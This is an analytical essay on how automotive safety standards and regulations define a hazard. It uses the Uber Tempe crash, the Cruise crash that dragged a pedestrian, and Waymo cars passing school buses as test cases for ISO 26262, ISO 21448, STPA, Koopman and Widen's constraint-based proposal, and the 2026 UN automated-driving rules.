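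Illegal behaviour is not always hazardous. A car that overstays a parking limit, for example, endangers nobody. But breaking a traffic rule can be a sign of danger before anyone is hurt, and NHTSA has acted on such violations before. Koopman and Widen mention a recall of a driving automation system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The system was following its specification when it did this. They also describe NHTSA as usually linking a defect to a pattern of losses. The school-bus recall goes a little beyond that approach, because Waymo's filing reports no losses.

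Waymo, however, claims "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers" in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If this is right, it is a good reason to want more of these cars on the road. But it is weak evidence of how they behave around school buses, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury figures. A car can be safer than a human driver on average and still behave dangerously in a way its maker could fix. Koopman and Widen also note that NHTSA has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall balance of risk when deciding on defects.

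### Describing a limit on a recall form

US law defines a defect broadly enough for NHTSA to seek a remedy without finding a component fault. The recall form, however, suits recalls of faulty parts. Manufacturers use it to report the part number, the share of vehicles with the defect, the cause, and how the new component differs from the old one. Waymo's filings give no part number. Like Tesla's for Autopilot, they put the share at 100 per cent and give no cause.

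After the recall for the towed truck, NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended form with the part number, name and description of the component involved. The filing lists the whole driving system. NHTSA's record of the Cruise recall puts self-driving software under ["electrical system"], and neither entry would help an engineer find the problem.

The timing of Waymo's recalls is also unusual. In all four up to December 2025, the company had updated every affected car before it filed. It finished the update for gates and chains more than four months before filing. Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, also treated the fix as coming before the recall when writing to Waymo about the Austin incidents, asking whether the company planned "to file a recall for the fix".

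Such a recall does not prompt anyone to bring in a car, but it puts on public record what the company thinks went wrong and when it says the problem ended. In its school-bus query, NHTSA relies on this record to compare later incidents with the date Waymo said the update was complete.

The form misleadingly presents a limit of capability as a discrete defect that one update removes. Software makes some errors in recognising barriers, and an update may lower the error rate without bringing it to zero. Cruise's estimate of how often a dangerous collision might recur was more informative than anything comparable in Waymo's filings. Rates from before and after the update would let NHTSA judge whether the remaining risk was reasonable.

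Some of Waymo's 2026 recalls describe such limits more openly. In April an empty car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car had perceived the water well enough but responded wrongly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes an interim remedy that restricts where and when the cars may drive if flooding is likely. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

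Errors in freeway construction zones have been harder to fix. Six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into such zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and filed the recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles, on 2 July. In November it recalled 4,488 vehicles after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, as Hale (2026) reports in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. This time Waymo had no final fix, and it took its cars off freeways until it has one.

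## Which other definitions of hazard would cover these crashes, and at what cost?

A better definition of a hazard would have to cover three different incidents: Uber's car failing to brake for a pedestrian in Tempe, Cruise's car dragging a woman during a programmed pullover, and Waymo's cars driving past stopped school buses without hitting anyone. ISO keeps the malfunction clause and uses a companion standard for hazards that don't involve a malfunction. The main alternatives are Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents as control problems, a 2024 proposal by Koopman and Widen to define safety through constraints, and the vehicle rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026.

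### Two standards for one car

Engineers have good reasons to treat malfunctions and functional insufficiencies separately, in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 respectively. Failure rates and fault injection are useful for a worn memory cell, but neither would reveal a missing rule about jaywalkers. A merged standard would still need both sets of methods. The narrow definition of hazard also keeps the work on malfunctions finite, as it did in the brake study by Becker and colleagues.

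ISO seems likely to keep this arrangement in the third edition of ISO 26262. According to ISO's project record, the vocabulary volume, which defines a hazard, was still a working draft when its comment period closed on 3 March 2026. The draft's scope still covers "possible hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related electrical and electronic systems, and it includes interactions between those systems only as a source of such hazards. The definition will therefore probably keep its malfunction clause, though ISO can still change the draft at this early stage.

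As written, the two standards cover all three cases. ISO 21448 defines a hazard by the vehicle's hazardous behaviour, which can include driving at a pedestrian, moving off with someone underneath, or passing a bus while children are getting off. None of these requires a malfunction, and passing the bus doesn't require a collision to count as hazardous.

But the two teams that apply the standards can both leave a cause unaddressed, as the Cruise crash shows. Engineers looking for faults might have found the mislabelled lane edge in the map and judged it harmless, since it would only make the car drive a little further before parking. Engineers looking for insufficiencies might have found that the software could mistake a frontal impact for a side impact. They could have judged that harmless in the outermost lane, where the car was supposed to stay put. Each judgement is reasonable if the other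 part works, but in this crash neither part worked, so the car dragged the pedestrian.

Koopman and Widen point out that carmakers using ISO 26262 usually assess hazards one at a time and treat the car as safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. The standard doesn't explicitly require them to add up the risks or study how unrelated hazards affect one another. If a company accepts 20 hazards that might each seriously injure someone once in 100 million miles, the car as a whole could seriously injure someone once in five million miles. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends calculating the total risk.

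A company can close much of this gap without a new definition. It can keep one list of hazardous behaviours for the whole car and have both teams work backwards from it, dividing the search for causes between them. A behaviour such as "moves with a person underneath" then stays on the list whichever team finds the cause.

Some engineers might prefer to read "design intent" as the purpose behind the specification, so that all three incidents count as malfunctions without the companion standard. Koopman and Widen reject this kind of reinterpretation because companies that care mainly about compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest reading, and because a standard should not depend on unofficial guidance about what its words mean. I find this convincing, because the companies best placed to apply the broader reading are also the ones that would pay for it.

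### Leveson's systems theory

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. The definition doesn't require a failure, so it applies whether a broken part, a bad rule or a management decision put the system in that state.

Leveson's argument begins with the difference between reliability and safety. A reliable part does what its specification requires, while safety depends on how all the parts behave together. High reliability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A car that won't start is unreliable but harmless. Leveson's example of reliable parts in an unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief, expected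 signal as they unfolded, and the software interpreted it as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software each met their requirements, but nobody had made the software ignore the signal.

Leveson therefore treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. A controller, which may be software, a person or an organisation, acts according to a model of what it controls. Control becomes unsafe if the controller omits a necessary action, takes a dangerous one, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or continues too long. This often happens because the model is wrong. The table applies this scheme to the three cases.

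| Case | Controller | Unsafe control | Error in the controller's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tempe | Driving software | Omits braking | The object is still, or moving along the next lane |
| Tempe | Uber's managers | Assign one operator and rarely check the video | A lone operator will keep watching |
| Cruise | Driving software | Pulls over with a person underneath | Something hit the side of the car |
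| School buses, autumn 2025 | Driving software | Ends the stop too soon | The car is blocking a priority vehicle |
| School bus, January 2026 | Remote assistant | Gives the car the wrong answer | The bus has no active signals |

Leveson's control structure includes Uber's managers and Waymo's remote assistant alongside the software, although neither is part of a car. It extends up to company management and government, so it can include the NTSB's findings about Uber's oversight, most of which fall outside the ISO 21448 causal chain. It also shows why it is a mistake to ask whether the software or the operator caused the Tempe crash, since Uber had designed the two as a single system for controlling the car.

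The definition also lets an engineer identify a hazard before anyone is hurt. One hazardous state is a car heading for a person with less distance left than it needs to stop. By the earlier estimates, Uber's car entered that state about 2.2 seconds before impact, given its braking limits, and its software registered an emergency a second later. For the school buses, the hazardous state is a car moving past a bus whose stop arm is out, and the worst-case condition is a child stepping out from in front of the bus.

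Because the definition refers to the worst case, however, a literal reader could call ordinary driving a hazard. At 30 mph a car needs about 10 m to stop even with very hard braking, and city drivers constantly pass pedestrians who are closer than that. If one of those pedestrians steps into the road, the result may be a loss. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to the analysis method built on the theory, addresses this by limiting hazards to states that should be prevented, which excludes states a system must be in to do its job. That is sensible advice, but an engineer then has to decide how close to pedestrians a car can pass as a normal part of driving, so the judgement about reasonable risk is still needed, at a different point in the analysis.

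The method also uses no probabilities, which Leveson considers misleading for software and human decisions. This avoids false precision, but it also means the analysis cannot determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed pedestrian, which was the trade-off behind Uber's action suppression. Uber would still have needed data on both kinds of error.

### Safety as a set of constraints

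Koopman and Widen keep more of the existing vocabulary. They change the concepts around the definition of a hazard without offering a new definition, and they suggest that ISO 26262 could reasonably keep its narrower terms.

| Term | ISO 26262 | Koopman and Widen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm or loss | Harm: physical injury or damage to people's health | Loss: any adverse outcome, including damage to property, the environment or the system, and "negative societal externalities" |
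| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | Probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, combined with its importance to stakeholders |
| Safety constraint | – | A limit that stakeholder requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system |
| Safe or acceptable | Safety: absence of unreasonable risk | Acceptable: meets all safety constraints, as a safety case shows |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Absence of unreasonable risk can be one constraint among several. Others might limit total risk, forbid a particular pattern of harm, or require the car to obey traffic law.

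The proposal is broad because of the incidents that prompted it. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later counted 74. No one could definitively show that any of these cases had injured a person. Often a car had stopped because it could not handle a situation, which made a crash less likely but blocked a fire engine. Other robotaxis dragged downed power lines along a street, got stuck in wet concrete, or stopped in large numbers when a concert overloaded the phone network. One robotaxi hit the back half of an articulated bus because the car's software was tracking only the front half. Koopman and Widen also include a case in which a driver-supervised car injured a child getting off a school bus.

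Their definitions handle the three test cases well. For the school buses, a constraint to stay stopped is enough, so nobody has to show that a particular pass endangered a child. They discuss the Cruise crash directly and object to moving a car without first finding out where an injured pedestrian is. An engineer could write that objection as a constraint almost word for word. For Tempe, their definition of a loss includes a note that allocating blame does not affect whether a loss occurred. They also disregard whether a safety driver was present in their examples, because the same error could happen without one. That removes the defence that the operator should have braked.

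But constraints can conflict, and the proposal has no rule for choosing between them. Cruise's pullover rule and Waymo's rule against holding up priority vehicles can both help other road users, but both overrode the need to stay still. Koopman and Widen suggest a rule that a car should leave the travel lanes when a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk its software calculates. Read literally, that rule would have required the Cruise car to move when rescuers arrived. They offer it only as an example, and a careful engineer would add an exception, but someone has to notice that the exception is needed.

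Some of the losses Koopman and Widen include are also outside an engineer's control. For example, robotaxis might attract passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer per mile than cars. A city might well consider this before issuing permits, but an engineer working on pedestrian detection can do nothing about it. A safety case that covers everything from brake hardware to bus ridership would also be hard to review. Koopman and Widen present their definitions as the start of a discussion, and the most useful part is probably the idea that some behaviour is unacceptable even if it leaves the average risk unchanged.

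### The United Nations rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which works under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. One, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. The other is a global technical regulation for a wider group that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

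UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. A United Nations legal notice (2026) contradicts this for No. 185. The notice, dated 30 July, still calls the regulation a draft and gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027. The global regulation also does not automatically become American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each participating country should start a process to adopt some or all of it, and can give notice if it finds that it cannot.

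Under the central test, an automated driving system must not create unreasonable risk and must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a law firm's summary of the adopted text. The UN's older Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, combined these requirements by defining unreasonable risk as more risk than a competently and carefully driven car would pose. A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, also requires manufacturers to document that a system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" to occupants and other road users.

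Under ISO 26262, there is no hazard without malfunctioning behaviour. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) gives failures a much smaller role. It divides driving performance into nominal, critical and failure situations, and the car has to remain safe in all three. Gardner likewise describes a duty to mitigate risks from "system limitations or failures". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, describes a June proposal that would require manufacturers to document whether the system responds to failures with a fallback, with redundant or diverse equipment, or by withdrawing automated functions.

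Three clauses from the draft that NHTSA published for comment in January 2026 bear directly on the test cases. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade association, quotes all three in its objections:

- "The driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions." Uber's car would have broken this rule in Tempe, unless a lawyer could attribute the collision to Herzberg or the operator.
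- After a collision, the car must mitigate further harm, which includes "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". Cruise's car broke this rule one-twentieth of a second after it stopped.
- The system "shall comply with traffic rules". Waymo's cars broke the rules on stopped school buses without touching anyone.

None of these clauses requires an investigator to know what the designers intended. The rule about staying stationary is the most impressive, because it would have prevented the dragging even with a misjudged impact and a faulty map. The Alliance objects that help may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. This is a fair concern when a car has stopped on a railway crossing, for example, but a weak argument for letting software move a car after it hits a person. An exception for immediate danger would solve most of the problem.

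The rules apply less clearly to the Tempe crash, because Uber was testing the car and had not submitted it for approval. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on crash causation, would require a manufacturer to analyse the root cause of any collision its system had during real-world testing. If the system had helped cause the crash, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the relevant factors. Such a rule might have kept Uber's tracking software out of a production car, but it would not have protected Herzberg.

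Outcome-based law leaves ISO's division between functional safety and SOTIF in place. A proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would list China's standards for both as references in the UN guidance, so companies could use them together to produce evidence for one overall claim. Outcome-based law may also last longer than definitions that depend on a specification, because some newer cars use end-to-end systems. In these systems, a learned model turns sensor data into driving commands with few separate steps that engineers can check. According to a Japanese summary on GlobalAutoRegs, governments and companies broadly agree that No. 185 can apply to such systems, though they also recognise the importance of finding root causes. If the car in the Tempe crash had used an end-to-end system, investigators might have had no sequence of labels to read.

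General AI rules also do not require a malfunction. The EU's AI Act (2024) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems. Both definitions cover Tempe and the Cruise dragging without requiring an argument about design intent, although the AI Act does not define "incident" itself. Passing a school bus without injuring anyone is not an incident under either definition, but it fits the OECD's separate term "AI hazard", which means an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Act's definition has little practical effect on carmakers, because the Act as enacted exempts vehicles under EU type approval from most of its duties, including incident reporting.

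### When can the analysis stop?

Under broader definitions of hazard, engineers have no clear point at which to stop looking, whereas a search for departures from a specification can end once they have checked the whole specification. At a UN meeting in May 2026, the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that some experts then questioned whether a car should have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so the proposal was less odd than their question suggests, and the experts agreed to discuss it further. The Alliance makes the same complaint about "reasonably foreseeable" situations, warning that manufacturers face an "infinite test space" without guidance on how many scenarios are enough.

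Measuring the overall risk on the road is difficult. To show with 95 per cent confidence that serious collisions happen less than once in 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without one. (If the true rate is exactly one in 100 million, the chance of seeing none in that distance is about 5 per cent.) At two million miles a week, roughly Waymo's mileage in late 2025, this takes almost three years. A single serious collision raises the requirement to about 474 million miles. The company will also change its software many times in that period, and each change makes the earlier miles weaker evidence.

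*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* similarly concludes that the test distance for higher automation levels is not feasible if engineers derive it in the same way as for Level 2. A draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests about as much real-world driving for Level 3 as for a modern Level 2 system. That much driving is feasible, but it seems unlikely to demonstrate the lower risk needed when the driver may stop watching the road.

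Rare situations make the problem worse. Koopman and Widen warn that hazards may have a heavy-tailed distribution, with a great many that each occur very seldom. If a fleet meets each of 1,000 different hazards once in a billion miles, it meets one of them every million miles on average, and fixing any one removes only a thousandth of those encounters. A developer could work on them for years and still deploy a car with most of them unresolved.

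These are serious drawbacks, but the malfunction definition does not avoid them. It lets engineers finish looking for malfunctions while the danger from missing requirements stays in the car. Engineers in other fields manage with broader definitions. Koopman and Widen quote ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. It limits the work to a device's intended use and foreseeable misuse. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard, a designated authority decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The list of hazards is never strictly complete under either standard, so someone decides that it is good enough and takes responsibility for that decision.

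For automated cars, that decision also has to remain open to revision after release. UNECE reports that the UN rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Monitoring is a reasonable response to hazards nobody could have listed, but it doesn't justify omitting foreseeable ones, since the first evidence of a missed hazard may be an injured pedestrian.

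### How careful is a careful driver?

Comparison with a competent and careful driver makes the idea of reasonable risk more specific, but there is no agreed way to measure competence and care. The Alliance objects to the comparison for this reason and quotes NHTSA's admission that the necessary data, methods and metrics "do not yet exist". Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, views the comparison more favourably but agrees that it is insufficient without objective criteria.

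The Alliance wants regulators to rely on absence of unreasonable risk until research produces a better measure. Consumer Reports objects that American officials mostly decide what is unreasonable through defect and noncompliance cases. Under the Alliance's proposal, manufacturers would therefore make the first judgement, and NHTSA would usually step in only after something had gone wrong. Consumer Reports wants someone independent to assess the safety case, which seems the better answer to a vague standard. The Alliance replies that no jurisdiction yet has the expertise to do this in the depth envisaged by the UN rules, and that will probably remain true for the next few years.

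The guidance may leave manufacturers a lot of freedom. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general concept. Each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept, and no approach would count as better than the others. Two companies could then define the careful driver differently and reach different conclusions about the same manoeuvre.

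In the test cases, this seems to matter less for gross errors than for close calls. Whether a careful driver would have avoided the first impact in the Cruise crash depends on a few tenths of a second of reaction time. But no careful driver who knew that a person might be under the car would have pulled over. In Tempe, an attentive driver would probably have stopped or at least slowed considerably.

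The school bus cases show why the definition should use a careful driver as its standard rather than an average one. In Austin in January 2026, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as the Waymo car. The Waymo car behaved normally compared with the traffic around it that morning, but a competent and careful driver would have waited.

Many companies prefer a test called positive risk balance, which requires automated cars to cause less harm overall than human drivers. This test would miss the buses. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves all road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people had been dying, 20 of them pedestrians, the system would reduce the total to 50 but raise pedestrian deaths to 40. Many pedestrians would reasonably refuse to call it safe. I think Koopman and Widen are right that a single total cannot settle the question, although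 a regulator who blocked such a system would also have to justify the deaths it could have prevented.

### Judging a car after the crash

Every broad definition of hazard has the same hindsight problem as ISO 21448's functional insufficiencies. After a death, almost any risk that contributed to it can look unreasonable.

The UN negotiators have struggled with this question. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would remove "collision" from the examples of a failure to meet the requirements, because some collisions are unavoidable or have nothing to do with the automated car. Similarly, under SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), deviations, degradations and limitations found in service would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of their frequency and severity supported that conclusion. Both proposals would prevent a single crash from being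 treated as proof against a manufacturer. But SAE's test needs data on frequency, and one crash provides almost none, so a regulator that demanded a rate before acting could wait too long to address a problem as plain as the Cruise pullover.

A fairer test is what the company knew or could easily have found out before the crash. Uber's operator training covered jaywalkers, so criticising its software for lacking a rule about them doesn't rely on hindsight. Cruise can more plausibly say that it didn't foresee the exact sequence of events in San Francisco, but that defence is much weaker for the general possibility that a car that has just hit something might have a person underneath.

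Written safety cases make this test easier to apply because they record what a company considered and why it accepted the remaining risk. Lawyers can also use them as evidence against the company. The Alliance fears that the UN's absolute requirements, combined with the wide access to company documents in American lawsuits, would create an unprecedented legal burden. It wants courts to stop treating internal safety analyses as admissions. A company that expects to see its list of hazards in court has a reason to keep the list short, and a broad definition makes the list longer. But fully protecting these analyses would deprive injured people of the best evidence that a company knew about a danger and did nothing. Regulators could reduce the incentive to omit hazards by requiring the list and having someone outside the company check it for obvious omissions, so that a company would also take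 a risk by leaving out jaywalkers.

Consumer Reports wants crash reports to state whether a relevant system failure occurred, whether the car was outside its intended conditions, whether remote staff were involved, and how many miles the fleet had driven. Investigators could then distinguish crashes caused by broken parts from those caused by bad rules without first deciding whether the car had presented a hazard.
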